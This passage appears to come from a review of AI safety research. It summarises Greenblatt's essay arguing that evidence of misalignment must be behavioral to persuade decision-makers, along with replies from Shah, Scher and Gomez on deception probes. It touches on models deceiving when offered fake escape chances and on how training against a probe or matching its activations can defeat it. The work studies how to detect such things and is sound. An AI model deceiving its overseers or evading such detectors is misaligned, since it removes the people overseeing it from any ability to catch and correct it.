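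Testing a model with altered activations or weights measures its fragility, or how easily it can be made to misbehave. This is separate from how often it misbehaves in normal use. A developer needs to know both before releasing a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can change them.

### Does evidence of misalignment have to be behavioral?

Ryan Greenblatt's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025) argues that even if an internal test correctly shows that a model is dangerous, other people probably won't act on it unless the evidence includes behavior they can understand. Suppose an internal method predicts that an action would have terrible consequences, but nobody can see why, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts this would persuade decision-makers to take costly steps, such as withdrawing the model, even if the method had strong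 scientific support.

The same would apply to a deception probe that flags deception more often when researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape. Greenblatt still sees uses for internal methods, such as finding prompts that lead to clearly dangerous actions. But he warns that a sufficiently optimized search might make any model look misaligned. Jiang and colleagues' comparisons with the original models and with random changes help guard against this.

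Greenblatt cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as someone who seems to disagree. Amodei has written that it is hard to rally support for addressing AI risks because we can't catch models "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. Greenblatt takes this to mean that interpretability could provide the missing convincing evidence.

Rohin Shah replied that internal and behavioral evidence can work together. If a reliable deception probe raises an alarm, researchers can investigate and either produce evidence that others understand or discover that the alarm was false. Shah worried that Greenblatt's essay might wrongly discourage work on probes. His reply is persuasive when the model's actions are simple enough for people to judge, but Greenblatt is most concerned with actions whose harm people can't understand.

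Another commenter, Aaron Scher, thought the conclusion was probably right but the argument for it was weak. Scher suggested studying how earlier evidence of danger led to action, as with tobacco and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scher also noted that existing examples of AI misbehavior have had little effect on public debate, so behavioral evidence may not be enough either. Greenblatt accepts that evidence can help researchers form accurate beliefs even if it fails to convince the public.

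Greenblatt also wants detectors robust enough for developers to use repeatedly while improving a model. A reader on Redwood Research's website, where the essay also appeared, asked whether this is possible, because optimizing against a detector may produce misalignment that it can't detect. Frozen-copy rewards reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

Francesca Gomez drew a comparison with medicine, where doctors sometimes act on a recording of brain activity even when the patient has no outward symptoms, because similar patterns have predicted illness before. People might similarly trust a deception probe if its alarms had reliably predicted bad behavior. But that track record would itself be behavioral evidence, and it might no longer apply once a developer had matched the activations the probe relies on or trained the model against the probe.
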